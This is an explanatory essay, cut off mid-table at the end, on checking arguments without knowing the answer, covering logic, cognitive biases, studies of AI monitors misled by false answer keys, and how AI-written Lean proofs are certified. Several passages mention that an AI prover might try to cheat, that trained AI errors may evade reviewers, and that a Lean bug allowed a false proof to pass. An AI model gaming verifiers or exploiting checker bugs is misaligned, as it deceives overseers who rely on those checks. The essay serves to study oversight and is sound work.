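# Checking Reasoning Without Knowing the Answer in Proof, Law and Science Review

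## What does it mean to check reasoning without knowing the answer?

People often have to judge an argument whose conclusion they cannot test for themselves. An appeal judge did not see the crime, and a scientist refereeing a journal paper seldom has the means to repeat the experiment. Both can still examine how well the reasons given support the conclusion. This is an answer-blind check, in which the checker has the argument but not the correct answer. Courts, journals and mathematicians have long relied on such checks. The problem now also arises in a new form, as AI systems write long arguments on subjects their users do not understand.

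In logic, an argument is a set of premises offered in support of a conclusion. A reader can ask whether the conclusion is true, whether the premises are true, and whether the conclusion follows from the premises. People can easily mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

*Validity and Soundness*, in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, gives the standard definitions. An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are true. It is sound if it is valid and its premises are true. In one of the encyclopedia's examples, the premises are that every toaster is made of gold and that anything made of gold is a time-travel device, and the conclusion is that every toaster is a time-travel device. The premises and conclusion are all false, but the argument is valid because no possible situation makes both premises true and the conclusion false.

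Few arguments outside mathematics meet that standard. A doctor who infers an infection from a fever and a blood test has good reasons but no guarantee of being right. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* (2004) describes a logic for such cases, in which true premises support the conclusion to some degree and a valid deductive argument gives the strongest support. Inferential support is how strongly premises bear out a conclusion, whether or not they guarantee it.

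The encyclopedia entry *Logic* (2006) distinguishes whether an argument's premises are true, which depends on the state of the world, from how strongly they confirm the conclusion, which is supposed to be independent of it. A checker can therefore hope to assess the support without first finding out what the world is like.

### One argument in four versions

Suppose Ana is at home, where she cannot see the town library, and a friend sends her an argument that it is open. The friend might reason well or badly, and in either case the library might be open or closed.

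| | The library is open | The library is closed |
|---|---|---|
| **Good reasoning:** "The library is open all day every Tuesday. Today is Tuesday. So it is open." | Valid and sound. | Valid but unsound. The council ended Tuesday opening last month, so the first premise is false. |
| **Bad reasoning:** "Whenever the library is open, its lights are on. Its lights are on. So it is open." | Right answer, wrong reasoning. Both premises are true and the library happens to be open. | Invalid, with a wrong answer. Both premises are true, but the lights are on for the cleaners. |

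Within each row, the friend's words stay the same and only whether the library is open changes. Ana should therefore judge the reasoning the same way in both columns, so she cannot use that judgment to determine whether the library is open. If she spots the fault in the argument about the lights, she has learned that it does not prove the library is open, but not that the library is closed. If she approves the argument about Tuesdays, the library may still be closed.

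Working backwards from the answer is nearly as uninformative. According to an open textbook from the CAUL OER Collective, only the combination of true premises and a false conclusion settles whether an argument is valid, by proving it invalid. That combination is the bottom right cell, and Ana would have to know about the cleaners to use it.

She can also find the fault by keeping the form of the argument and changing its subject. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a deceptive example: every pope lives at the Vatican, and John Paul II lives at the Vatican, so John Paul II is a pope. All three statements were true during his papacy. But the same form leads from "all basketballs are round" and "the Earth is round" to "the Earth is a basketball." The form is invalid, so the argument about the pope is invalid too, and she can tell this without checking whether he was pope.

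The argument about the lights is invalid, but lit windows can still be good evidence that the library is open. If the staff always switch off the lights when they leave and the cleaners come once a month, "so it is probably open" is a reasonable conclusion. To judge that, Ana needs to know how often the lights are on when the library is closed. Outside formal logic, then, a checker doesn't need the answer but almost always needs some knowledge of the subject. A probable conclusion can also be false even when the premises are true and the reasoning is good.

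Right answers with wrong reasoning are common enough to matter. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues, 2026) found 24 of them among 237 AI-written solutions to hard physics questions. They seem to become more common as problems get harder. *Evaluating Step-by-step Reasoning Traces* (Lee and Hockenmaier, 2025) cites a rate of 51.8% for a collection of olympiad-level mathematics problems.

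### When checking is easier than producing

A person who could not have produced an argument may still be able to check it. *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets* (Basu and Sabin, 2026) uses the example of a Sudoku. Filling in the grid can take an hour of trial and error. Checking a completed grid only requires confirming that the printed clues are unchanged and that each of the 27 rows, columns and boxes contains every digit from 1 to 9, which needs no insight.

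Factorisation shows the same gap. Finding the two prime factors of 8,051 by trying the primes in order takes 23 divisions, but checking that they are 83 and 97 takes one multiplication. The gap widens quickly as the numbers get larger. In September 2026 Eric Lu, an engineer at the start-up Cognition, posted a 130-digit factor of RSA-260, a 260-digit public challenge number that had gone unsolved for decades. According to Scientific American's *Was this record-setting encryption crack a fluke—or the new normal?*, a colleague said the search may have taken at least seven months, and Lu explained almost nothing about the method. A single division confirmed the factor without that explanation.

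Computer scientists study the gap between finding an answer and checking one as the P versus NP problem. The Clay Mathematics Institute's *P vs NP* describes P as "easy to find" and NP as "easy to check". In Computational Complexity's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), the complexity theorist Lance Fortnow gives the example of finding 300 Facebook users who are all friends with one another. Nobody knows a method much faster than trying every group of 300, but a computer can check a given list of names by looking up only 44,850 pairs. Most computer scientists believe there is no fast way to find answers to such problems, but nobody has proved it.

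In these examples the checker tests an answer and can ignore the reasoning behind it. With a formal proof, the reasoning itself is also easier to check than to produce. Finding a proof may take years, but the checker only has to confirm that each line follows from earlier lines by a permitted rule.

The advantage disappears in several situations. One is checking a claim that something does not exist. A list of 300 names proves that a circle of friends exists, but nobody knows a comparably short way to prove, for networks in general, that there is none. Another is when somebody else chooses what the checker must judge. It is easy to write a program that eventually stops, but it can be extremely hard to decide whether a stranger's program does. The stranger's program may search for a counterexample to an unsolved conjecture and stop only if it finds one.

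Long informal arguments pose a further difficulty, and the one most relevant to AI. *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality* (2026) argues that evaluating a chain of reasoning typically takes more ability than judging its final answer, because the evaluator must verify many intermediate steps. On this view, a model that cannot tell whether an answer is right is unlikely to judge the reasoning reliably, so answer-blind checking would usually fail where people need it. The factorisation example is an exception, because someone with no idea how to factor a large number can still check a proposed factor by dividing. The argument has more force for prose, which has no equivalent test.

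In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) compared how well people and AI models solve mathematics problems with how well they check solutions. They spoiled the reasoning in correct worked solutions by removing a premise from the question, deleting an essential step, shuffling the steps or substituting a circular argument, but left the final answer unchanged. The 195 human participants solved 80.8% of the problems and recognised 74.5% of the spoiled solutions as flawed, and they spent less time grading than solving. Nine AI models each solved at least 94.7% of the problems, but the share of spoiled solutions they marked down ranged from 25.2% for OpenAI's o1 to 83.4% for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Sun and colleagues attribute much of the models' failure to detect flaws to the correct final answer, which the models could confirm.

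The contrast with people is probably less sharp than these figures suggest, because the human participants saw only problems derived from a grade-school collection, whereas the models also faced harder ones. What counts as a flaw is also open to dispute. Lee and Hockenmaier distinguish validity from coherence, which concerns whether earlier steps have prepared the reader for the present one. On their account, a step that follows a gap is incoherent but can still be valid, since a reader could fill the gap. Many of the models' worst results came on shuffled and deleted steps, which are largely failures of coherence, and people did little better than chance on the deleted steps. We can fairly say that a checker missed an error only if the checker knew how much the argument was allowed to leave out.

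### Three kinds of unanswered question

Some questions, such as whether a certain candidate will win next year's election, have no known answer today but will have one later. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Event Forecasting* (2026) places forecasting in a grey zone because nobody can verify a forecast when it is made, but they can once the outcome is known. Even then, the outcome is only a rough measure of the reasoning. A person who gives a one-in-six chance that a die will land on six has reasoned correctly, whichever number comes up. It therefore takes many forecasts to distinguish good judgement from luck.

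Other questions have yet to be settled by proof. The Riemann hypothesis, a conjecture of 1859 with deep consequences for the distribution of prime numbers, was one of them until 20 November 2026, when the mathematician Levent Alpöge announced that Anthropic's models had proved a generalised form of it. Aaronson (2026) reports in *The stochastic parrots have apparently proved the Riemann Hypothesis* that the proof fills 17.4 million lines of Lean, a proof assistant in which people or AI systems write proofs so that a machine can check every step. Someone reading one line a second without sleeping would need about 200 days to finish it. Even when a question can be settled by proof, it is hard to predict when that will happen. Fortnow does not expect to see P versus NP settled in his lifetime, while Scott Aaronson, also a complexity theorist, wrote in November 2026 that he felt a proof was not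 far off.

Many moral and strategic questions can't be settled by later events or by proof. Neither will show how much weight the interests of people not yet born deserve. A government that chooses sanctions over negotiation never sees what negotiation would have brought. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, the philosopher Carlsmith classes philosophy, futurism and some political debate as conceptual research, where people must rely on "just thinking about it". He considers humanity's record of reaching agreement in these areas much weaker than in the sciences or mathematics.

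Validity alone is of limited help with such questions because anyone can make a moral argument valid by adding the premise "if all this is so, then the conclusion holds". The disagreement is then about the new premise, which a check of validity does not assess. The checker still has to make that premise explicit and ask what supports it.

### Four practices, and the case of AI

Four established practices check arguments under these conditions, and they differ in what they treat as an error of inference:

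- In formal proof checking, software examines a proof line by line, and an error is any step that the rules of the logic do not permit.
- In appellate review, a higher court examines a lower court's decision, and an error is a misapplication of the law or a finding that the evidence on file could not reasonably support.
- In scientific peer review, other researchers read a study before a journal publishes it, and an error is a conclusion that the data and methods do not bear out.
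- In argument mapping, a person draws a diagram of which claims support or attack which others, and an error is a claim that rests on no reason, or on a reason that has no bearing on it.

Only formal proof checking demands validity. The others deal in degrees of support, so two competent checkers can disagree about the same argument.

AI systems already produce arguments faster than people can absorb them. On 6 October 2026 OpenAI released 372 results in mathematics and related fields. *The Mathocalypse* (Aaronson, 2026), written the next day, reports that almost none of the proofs had yet been understood by any human. One of them settled the Unique Games Conjecture, a statement about the difficulty of approximate optimisation. Aaronson's wife, the complexity theorist Dana Moshkovitz, had worked towards proving the conjecture for as long as he had known her, but she could not read the paper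 without help from an AI. Only some of the results came with a Lean proof, and *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts* (Gasarch, 2026) adds that Lean may confirm a different theorem from the one its users had in mind.

Reasoning is easier to check in mathematics, where a machine can do much of the work. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) examines a plan for AI systems to do the research that decides whether the next, more capable AI system is safe. Some of that research has no clear criteria for success, and human judgement about it is systematically flawed. In most sciences later experiments expose such mistakes, but here a mistake might come to light only after a dangerous system is in use. The overseer therefore needs a method that, as *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) puts it, stays reliable even when the overseer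 cannot reproduce the reasoning. Carlsmith doubts how far existing techniques can be extended, and finds it hard to see them enabling average crowd workers to evaluate new research in string theory.

Bowkis and colleagues also argue that AI errors are likely to be harder to find than human ones. Developers train AI systems partly on human approval, so training penalises the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the rest. The argument is not backed by measurements. If they are right, reviewers will catch a smaller share of an AI system's mistakes than their record with human mistakes suggests.

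## Does knowing the answer make a checker better or worse?

To measure how many errors a checker catches, researchers need to know where the errors are. They therefore test checkers on questions with known answers, and often show the checker the answer too. This could affect the checker's judgment, because people judge an argument differently when they know, or think they know, whether its conclusion is true. Psychologists had measured this effect long before anyone looked for it in AI.

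### Believing the conclusion

Evans, Barston and Pollard (1983), in *On the conflict between logic and belief in syllogistic reasoning*, gave students arguments with two premises and asked whether the conclusion followed. Half the arguments were valid, and half had conclusions that most people would believe. One invalid argument was that no addictive things are cheap and some cigarettes are cheap, so some addictive things are not cigarettes. The conclusion is obviously true, but it doesn't follow from the premises, because they allow for every addictive thing to be an expensive cigarette.

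| Share of students who accepted the conclusion | Experiment 1 (24 students) | Experiment 2 (64 students) | Experiment 3 (32 students) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Valid, believable | 92% | 86% | 91% |
| Valid, unbelievable | 46% | 62% | 53% |
| Invalid, believable | 92% | 66% | 67% |
| Invalid, unbelievable | 8% | 13% | 6% |

Belief bias is the tendency to accept believable conclusions and reject unbelievable ones, whatever the logic. In the first experiment, students accepted believable conclusions equally often from valid and invalid arguments. In the third, stricter instructions stressed that students should answer "yes" only if the conclusion followed from the passage alone, but students still accepted two-thirds of the invalid arguments with believable conclusions.

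The students could reason, and they reasoned better when they found the conclusion unbelievable. Validity changed their acceptance of unbelievable conclusions by 38 to 49 percentage points, but of believable ones by at most 24. *The source of belief bias effects in syllogistic reasoning*, by Newstead, Pollard and colleagues, describes two main explanations. One is that people look at the conclusion first and examine the logic only if they find the conclusion unbelievable. The other is that they misunderstand what it means for a conclusion to follow necessarily. The first explanation is more worrying for anyone who relies on checkers, because it means that people don't check the logic when they already believe the conclusion. Recordings of the students' explanations fit it fairly well. According to the summary in *Belief bias, logical reasoning and presentation order on the syllogistic evaluation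 task*, by Lambell, Evans and Handley, belief had most influence on students who mentioned the conclusion first, while those who began with the premises reasoned better.

The basic effect has replicated. *Individual differences in working memory capacity and resistance to belief bias* (Robison and Unsworth, 2016) found that 157 participants were slower and less accurate when an argument's validity conflicted with the believability of its conclusion.

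### Knowing how things turned out

Knowing how a decision turned out can influence a checker just as beliefs can. *Outcome bias in decision evaluation* (Baron and Hershey, 1988) describes a 55-year-old man whose heart condition had forced him to stop working. A bypass operation would relieve his pain and add five years to his life expectancy, but 8% of patients died from it. His physician decided to operate. Twenty students rated the thinking behind the decision on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). Their average rating was 0.85 when they read that the operation had succeeded and −0.05 when they read that the man had died, although the physician had known the same things in both versions. The experimenters asked eight students whether outcomes should count, and the seven who said no still showed the bias.

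An outcome can be valid evidence about a decision. If a physician might have known more than the person judging him, a patient's death is some reason to suspect that he overlooked something. Baron and Hershey accept this, so they also tested gambles on a fair roulette wheel, where the person deciding could not have known more than the person judging. In one case, a man took a certain $200 instead of an 80% chance of $300. On a scale from −30 to 30, students rated his decision 15.1 when they learned that the gamble would have paid nothing, and 9.3 when it would have paid $300.

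The study had only twenty students, and each saw both versions of every case. Many remembered their earlier rating and repeated it, which probably hid some of the bias. Aiyer, Kam and colleagues (2023), in *Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, repeated the heart case with 692 people, each of whom read only one outcome. Ratings after a success and after a failure differed by 0.77 standard deviations in one version of the case and 1.1 in another. The gap was still 0.64 among people who said that outcomes should not matter, though that estimate is imprecise.

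A checker who knows the answer may not be able to set it aside. In Fischhoff's *Hindsight ≠ foresight*, people who learned how an event had turned out changed their minds about which facts had been relevant, and were largely unaware of doing so. They also overestimated how much they would have known without being told. Withholding the answer is therefore safer than asking people to ignore it. Some journals apply this idea by having reviewers judge a study before its results are known.

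### Trusting the source

People checking an AI's work on an unfamiliar subject usually have an opinion about the AI, even if they may have none about its conclusion. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) recruited 106 freelancers to answer 48 two-choice questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation of Lojban, an invented language. For each question, participants estimated which answer was right and then read an answer from GPT-4, a 2023 model. They knew that GPT-4's answers were usually, but not always, correct. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving a final estimate.

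The research made participants more confident in the AI's answer, even when it was wrong. They often treated a failure to find contrary evidence as support. After reading about a point of law, one participant wrote, "I had no choice but to lean towards the answer AI provided".

Their research was of some use, since their confidence rose less when the AI was wrong than when it was right. But they answered only 73% to 74% of the questions correctly, and would have scored 75% by accepting every answer from the AI. Half of them also had a list of AI-written questions to guide their research, which made no overall difference. Specialists with more time might well have done better. Still, a checker who defers to a usually reliable AI will look competent on most tests but add no protection when the AI is wrong.

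### AI monitors with and without an answer key

Yeadon and colleagues tested how much AI checkers depend on being told the answer. They took 79 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions, and had three AI models solve each one in numbered steps. Of the 237 solutions, 130 were sound, 83 reached a wrong answer, and 24 reached the right answer through wrong reasoning. The researchers planted none of the errors.

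Eight models then acted as monitors, checking each solution for errors and identifying the first false step. They did this several times with different information.

| What the monitor had | Balanced accuracy | Flawed solutions in which it named the right step |
|---|---|---|
| Blind: the question and the solution | 0.637 | 26% |
| Hint: also the correct answer, described as unverified | 0.712 | 29% |
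| Certified: also the correct answer, described as known to be correct | 0.796 | 38% |
| Revise: its own blind verdict, followed by the certified answer | 0.783 | 42% |

Balanced accuracy averages the share of flawed solutions that the monitor flags and the share of sound solutions that it passes. Guessing scores 0.5. From the blind to the certified condition, the detection rate for flawed solutions rose from 61.9% to 83.6% and the false alarm rate fell from 34.5% to 24.3%.

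Nearly all of the extra detection came from solutions with wrong answers, which a monitor could flag just by noticing that the answer differed from the certified one. The detection rate on these solutions rose by 30 percentage points, and every monitor flagged at least 85% of them once it had the certified answer. On the 24 solutions with a right answer and a hidden error, the detection rate fell from about 52% to about 44%. The uncertainty in that change runs from a fall of 20 points to a rise of 3, so there is no evidence that the answer helped and no firm evidence that it did harm. The instructions had warned the monitors that a correct answer can follow from a false step.

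A rule that flags a solution whenever its answer disagrees with the key would have scored 0.888 without checking any physics, well above the monitors' average, but it would have missed all 24 hidden errors.

### What happens when the key is false

The solutions compared so far might differ in other ways, so Yeadon and colleagues kept the solutions fixed and changed the answer key. They took 82 solutions with wrong answers and told seven of the monitors that each wrong answer was known to be correct. The monitors flagged 66 percentage points fewer of the solutions than when they had the correct answer key, and 39 points fewer than when they had no key.

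The false key even led monitors to accept errors they had already caught. In 177 cases, a monitor working blind had found the exact faulty step. Monitors passed 98 of these solutions with the false key, but only 2 with the truthful key.

The reverse test paired each of 50 sound solutions with a false key, a wrong answer that another model had given to the same question. Flagging rose by 58 points. In 83% of the newly flagged cases, the monitor blamed a step in the middle of the solution, although the reasoning was sound. False keys also misled stronger monitors. Without a key, Claude Fable 5 was the best of the eight monitors and flagged 83% of the wrong solutions. With the false key, it flagged 19%.

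A monitor with a trustworthy key has good reason to be less suspicious when the answers match. In this collection, 45% of all solutions contained an error, but only 16% of those with a correct answer did. However, the monitor then reports a judgement about the answer as though it were a judgement about the steps. Keys can also be wrong without anyone tampering with them. Of the 99 questions the researchers examined closely, 16 had an official answer that they considered incorrect or physically defective.

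### How firm are the 24 cases?

The result on hidden errors is less secure than the result on false keys, partly because it rests on only 24 solutions and partly because experts disagreed about them. Physicists labelled 174 of the 237 solutions, and two AI models separately debated all 237. The physicists and the AI models agreed on whether a solution contained an error 79% of the time. When both named a faulty step, they chose the same one 51% of the time, compared with 15% expected by chance. In a pilot with six human annotators, pairs agreed on the exact step only 43% of the time. The lead author settled the disputes without seeing who had proposed which label, and these decisions set the label for 16 of the 24 solutions.

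Most of the 24 errors were also minor. Eight were in reasoning that the model later repaired or abandoned, seven concerned side claims, and seven were calculation slips that did not affect the result. Only two solutions lacked a valid argument for their answer. In one, about a violin with a mute on its bridge, the model concluded that a resonance frequency goes down because the amplitude decreases. The frequency does go down, but because the mute adds mass. Two examples are very little evidence about whether a monitor can catch a right answer with a worthless argument.

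A further difficulty, which Yeadon and colleagues acknowledge, is that the people and models who prepared the labels could see the correct answers. If a right answer makes errors harder to see, some of the 130 "sound" solutions may contain unnoticed errors. These problems mostly do not affect the test that certified wrong answers as correct, because it depends mainly on whether the final answers were wrong, and the physicists and the AI models agreed on that 96% of the time.

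### Models that supply their own key

A model that can solve a problem can check a solution against its own answer even when it isn't given the correct one, and Sun and colleagues looked for signs that their models were doing this. Their collection has 1,001 solutions to school and competition problems with spoiled reasoning but correct final answers, and any grade below full marks counted as spotting the flaw. GPT-5 spotted the flaw in 52% of them and Gemini 3.1 Pro in 79%, while every model caught at least 97% of flawed solutions with wrong answers. People's detection rate was only six percentage points lower on the flawed solutions with correct answers than on those with wrong answers.

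The two sets contained different kinds of flaw, so comparing them alone can't isolate the effect of the answer. Sun and colleagues took spoiled solutions that four smaller, openly available models had wrongly passed, added 1 to the final answer and left the reasoning unchanged. The models then changed their verdict in 51% to 87% of cases. The researchers got similar rates by copying the internal activity that the altered answer had produced directly into the models.

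The answer clearly matters to the verdict, but the altered solutions also contain a new error, since the last line no longer follows from the one before. A model could reject them for that reason without checking the earlier steps any more carefully. The false-key test is more convincing because it leaves the solution unchanged.

Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, found a similar pattern when models judged their own work. They asked ten models to write deliberately flawed explanations and later to judge whether the explanations were flawed. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, the models scored 0.79 when the answer was wrong and 0.58 when it was right. These scores are hard to interpret because a model may have failed to write a flawed explanation. They also vary a lot between models. When the answer was right, GPT-4o scored 1 and GPT-5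 did no better than chance.

### Is a missing or reordered step a flaw?

In one problem from Sun and colleagues' study, a cyclist on a 60-mile trip stops after 20 miles and again 15 miles before the end, and the task is to find the distance between the stops. The spoiled solution goes from the 40 miles remaining after the first stop straight to the answer of 25 miles, leaving out the subtraction of 15. DeepSeek R1 noticed the gap but excused it as minor, which the researchers count as a failure.

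Every statement in that solution is true. Yeadon and colleagues count only false statements as errors and explicitly allow omitted derivations, so DeepSeek R1 was right by their standard.

The case against reordered steps is weaker still. In another problem, the solution contains all the necessary calculations but gives the total before the figures that make it up. GPT-5.4 gave it full marks, with a comment that the order was "not ideal". The order of the premises doesn't affect whether they guarantee the conclusion. Order does matter when a writer relies on a claim before proving it, because the proof may rest on the same claim, but this solution doesn't do that. GPT-5.4 did break the grading instructions, which included a jumbled solution as an example of poor work, but this is only arguably a failure to judge reasoning.

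Readers can disagree about whether an argument is circular. In a puzzle about 60 toy vehicles with twice as many cars as trucks, the spoiled solution surrounds its answer of 20 trucks with invented principles, but it also includes the remark that 20 and its double add up to 60. GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks because of that remark. Sun and colleagues call this a rationalisation, but a reader could reasonably count the remark as a check of the answer.

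Their missing premises are a much clearer case. There the researchers removed a fact from the question, and the solution used it regardless.

An omitted step matters less when any reader can fill it in, such as subtracting 15 from 40. In an argument about an unsolved problem, the missing step might be the whole difficulty, and a checker who fills it in has started judging their own argument. The low scores for deleted and shuffled steps therefore probably overstate how badly the models reason about easy problems. They are still a reason for concern about hard problems, where a habit of filling gaps generously could let a false step through.

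### When an answer key is worth having

A reliable answer key is still worth using, for instance by a teacher with hundreds of papers to mark. It exposes wrong conclusions quickly, and a cheap checker can use it nearly as well as an expensive one. Qwen3-32B, a small model, was barely better than guessing without the answer. With the certified answer, it flagged 96% of the wrong-answer solutions, compared with 99% for Claude Fable 5.

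The answer key also helps a checker find the fault once a wrong final answer has shown that there is one. On 19 solutions where the faulty step was the same according to the physicists, the AI models and the final label, the monitors named that step 38% of the time without the certified answer and 63% of the time with it.

Having the checker commit to a verdict before seeing the answer seems a sensible compromise, and it produced the best rate of naming the right step. But Yeadon and colleagues found that seeing the answer led monitors to wrongly withdraw 19% of their flags on solutions with hidden errors, as well as rightly withdrawing 41% of their flags on sound solutions. These figures exclude flags that the monitors would have dropped if merely asked to think again. Keeping a record of the first verdict would at least preserve the wrongly withdrawn flags.

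### Reading a score that came with a key

A score obtained with an answer key depends heavily on what share of the flawed solutions in the test have wrong answers. If that share is *w*, a rule that only compares answers will catch exactly that fraction of the flawed solutions and raise no false alarms, so its balanced accuracy is (1 + *w*)/2. In the physics collection *w* was 83 out of 107, which gives the 0.888 above. If half of the flawed solutions had reached the right answer, the same rule would score 0.75. If all of them had, it would score 0.5, the same as guessing. A high score with a key therefore shows that a checker can recognise wrong conclusions when given the right ones, but it is weak evidence that the checker can follow an argument.

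The blind score is the relevant one for questions that nobody can answer, preferably reported alongside a separate score for flawed solutions that reach the right answer. When Yeadon and colleagues looked only at solutions with correct answers, the monitors' average balanced accuracy was 0.586 without the answer key and 0.597 with it, both not far above guessing.

Even a score earned without the answer key may overstate how well a checker judges reasoning. Claude Fable 5 scored 0.844 without a key, but it may have solved many of the questions itself and compared answers, and the experiment can't show how often it did so. A harder test would use questions that the experimenters can answer and the checker can't. Recchia and colleagues' freelancers were in roughly that position, though they could consult an AI's answer, and they did no better than if they had believed everything the AI told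 them.

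## How can a proof be certified when nobody has read it?

A proof-checking program has no beliefs about the conclusion, so nothing like belief bias can affect it. But it needs far more detail than mathematicians normally give one another. Hales (2026) explains in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover* that every step of a formal proof is checked, down to the foundations of mathematics and the basic rules of logic.

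People used to write formal proofs by hand. The formal proof of the Kepler conjecture, which concerns the densest way to pack spheres, took about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that its AI had written a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 11 days. Nobody is going to read its 13 million lines, so confidence in the proof has to come from how a computer checks it.

### A small proof in Lean

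A proof in Lean has two parts. The formal statement sets out what the theorem claims, and the proof term is an expression, built by fixed rules, that proves it. The kernel is the small program that checks whether the term really proves the statement. Here is the good argument about the town library:

```
theorem library_open
    (Tuesday Open : Prop)
    (rule : Tuesday → Open)
    (today : Tuesday) :
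    Open :=
  rule today
```

- `theorem library_open` gives the theorem a name.
- `(Tuesday Open : Prop)` introduces two statements, "today is Tuesday" and "the library is open". `Prop` is Lean's term for a statement. The names are only for human readers, and `A` and `B` would work equally well.
- `(rule : Tuesday → Open)` is the premise that if today is Tuesday, the library is open. The label `rule` stands for a proof of that premise.
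- `(today : Tuesday)` is the premise that today is Tuesday, and `today` stands for a proof of it.
- `Open :=` gives the conclusion. Everything before `:=` is the formal statement.
- `rule today` is the proof term.

Every proof in Lean has a type, which is the statement it proves. A proof of "if Tuesday, then open" is a function that turns any proof of "Tuesday" into a proof of "open". The term `rule today` applies that function to `today`. The kernel confirms that `rule` takes a proof of `Tuesday`, that `today` is one, and that the result is a proof of `Open`, as the theorem requires.

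In the bad argument, the premise that the lights are on whenever the library is open would be `Open → Lit`, a function that takes a proof of `Open`. The argument supplies only a proof of `Lit`, so the kernel rejects it, even on a day when the library is open. The kernel would also accept the good argument after the council had ended Tuesday opening, because it checks only validity.

In mathematics the premises are usually definitions and a few axioms, which are statements that Lean accepts without proof. Sonny, in *What “Lean-Verified” Means, and What It Does Not*, gives a one-line example:

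```
theorem demo_honest : 2 + 2 = 4 := rfl
```

The term `rfl` proves that a thing equals itself, so the kernel must check that 2 + 2 and 4 are the same number. Lean defines addition one unit at a time. Unfolding the definition turns 2 + 2 into one more than 2 + 1, then into two more than 2 + 0, which is 4. If the theorem had 5 in place of 4, the two sides would not match and the kernel would reject the proof. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a proof depends on, and it shows that this proof depends on none.

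### Why the prover can be unreliable

Users write short commands instead of writing long proof terms by hand, and a large part of Lean called the elaborator turns the commands into terms. Increasingly, AI systems write the commands. All of this software can contain mistakes, and the AI might even be trying to cheat. If the kernel is sound, meaning that it never accepts a proof of a false statement, none of this can lead to a false theorem, because the kernel will reject any bad term that reaches it. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, calls the elaborator "untrusted by design" in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (de Moura, 2026).

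But the kernel is also software and may have bugs. Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, compares two ways of dealing with this. Under the de Bruijn criterion, the proof assistant stores the whole low-level proof, called a proof object, so that a separate program can check it later. Somebody who distrusts the proof assistant can write the checking program and then needs to trust only that program and the logic. Lean and Rocq, another proof assistant, work this way.

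The alternative dates from the 1970s, when computers had too little memory for proof objects. Robin Milner's Stanford LCF ran on a shared machine that could address little more than one megabyte. For its successor, Edinburgh LCF, Milner decided to keep the theorems and discard the proofs, as a lecturer with a small blackboard rubs out old steps to make room for new ones. The program has a data type called "theorem", and the rest of the program can create theorems only by calling functions in the kernel. One of these functions might take the theorems "if A then B" and "A" and return the theorem "B".

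Both designs protect users from a faulty prover. The LCF design uses much less memory, but it leaves no proof for another program to examine, so a sceptic must trust the kernel.

### The Riemann hypothesis

On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, posted a four-page note saying that he believed he and the company's AI, Claude, had proved the Riemann hypothesis. *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026) points out that such claims appear every year and almost all are wrong. Alpöge released this proof without a paper, only as Lean code, with 17 million lines in 175,187 files. According to *The Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, an online map of the code, two short files contain the whole claim, and the other 175,185 contain the proof.

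The following afternoon, the volunteers who maintain Lean and its mathematical library, Mathlib, certified that the statement and the proof were correct. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) expresses "full confidence" in the proof, although mathematicians had not yet worked out its ideas.

The certification follows four questions that the mathematician Kevin Buzzard had published on 12 November in the Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). He meant them for any Lean proof, and particularly for those written by AI. In substance they are:

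1. Does the formal statement match the theorem that people have in mind?
2. Does the code compile?
3. Does the code prove that statement, using only accepted axioms?
4. Is the proof valid according to independent checkers as well as Lean's own kernel?

Only people can answer the question about meaning. That question was unusually easy here because Mathlib already contained a statement of the Riemann hypothesis that experts had vetted. Software could answer the other three questions.

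**Compilation.** When code compiles, Lean has turned all of it into proof terms without an error. Very large proofs can be difficult to compile. Buzzard ran out of memory when he tried to compile Anthropic's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, and would not vouch for it until the company lent him a machine with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory. Alpöge's code compiled before anyone could have read it. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that all 175,187 files had compiled without errors by 16:43 UTC on the day of the announcement. Within a day, dozens of people had compiled the code and obtained the same proof file.

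**Statement comparison.** A library this large could define something else under a familiar name and prove a theorem about that instead. To rule this out, volunteers wrote a short "challenge" file that states the theorem using only Mathlib and leaves the proof blank. A tool called comparator then checks the submitted solution against it. According to Reservoir, Lean's package index, a pass guarantees that the solution proves the same statement, uses only permitted axioms and passes the kernel's check. The guarantee assumes, among other things, that the kernel is correct. Comparator and a second, independently written tool confirmed that Alpöge had proved Mathlib's statement. Sutherland found that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms.

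The list of axioms matters because Lean also allows proofs that rely on compiled code instead of the kernel. In *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), Ilunga used a bug in one of Lean's text-handling functions to produce a tiny false proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, with the blue check marks that normally indicate success. The kernel was not at fault, and the list of axioms shows that the false proof relies on compiled code. Alpöge's library used Lean 4.33.1, which has this bug, but its list of axioms shows that its proof does not rely on compiled code.

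**Independent checking.** Lean code can run programs while it compiles, and a malicious program might interfere with a kernel running alongside it. This was a realistic concern. On 22 July 2026 Lean (2026) had released a fix for a kernel bug, found with the help of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, that a program could exploit in just this way. The official Lean guidance classes AI-written proofs that nobody has reviewed as potentially malicious. The volunteers therefore exported the proof to a file of about 62 gigabytes that contains no code to run, and gave that file to several checkers. Some other checks worked directly on the compiled files. Sutherland's log for 20 November includes these results:

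| Checker | Relation to Lean's official kernel | Accepted the proof (UTC) |
|---|---|---|
| leanchecker | The official kernel, run again on every file | About 18:17 |
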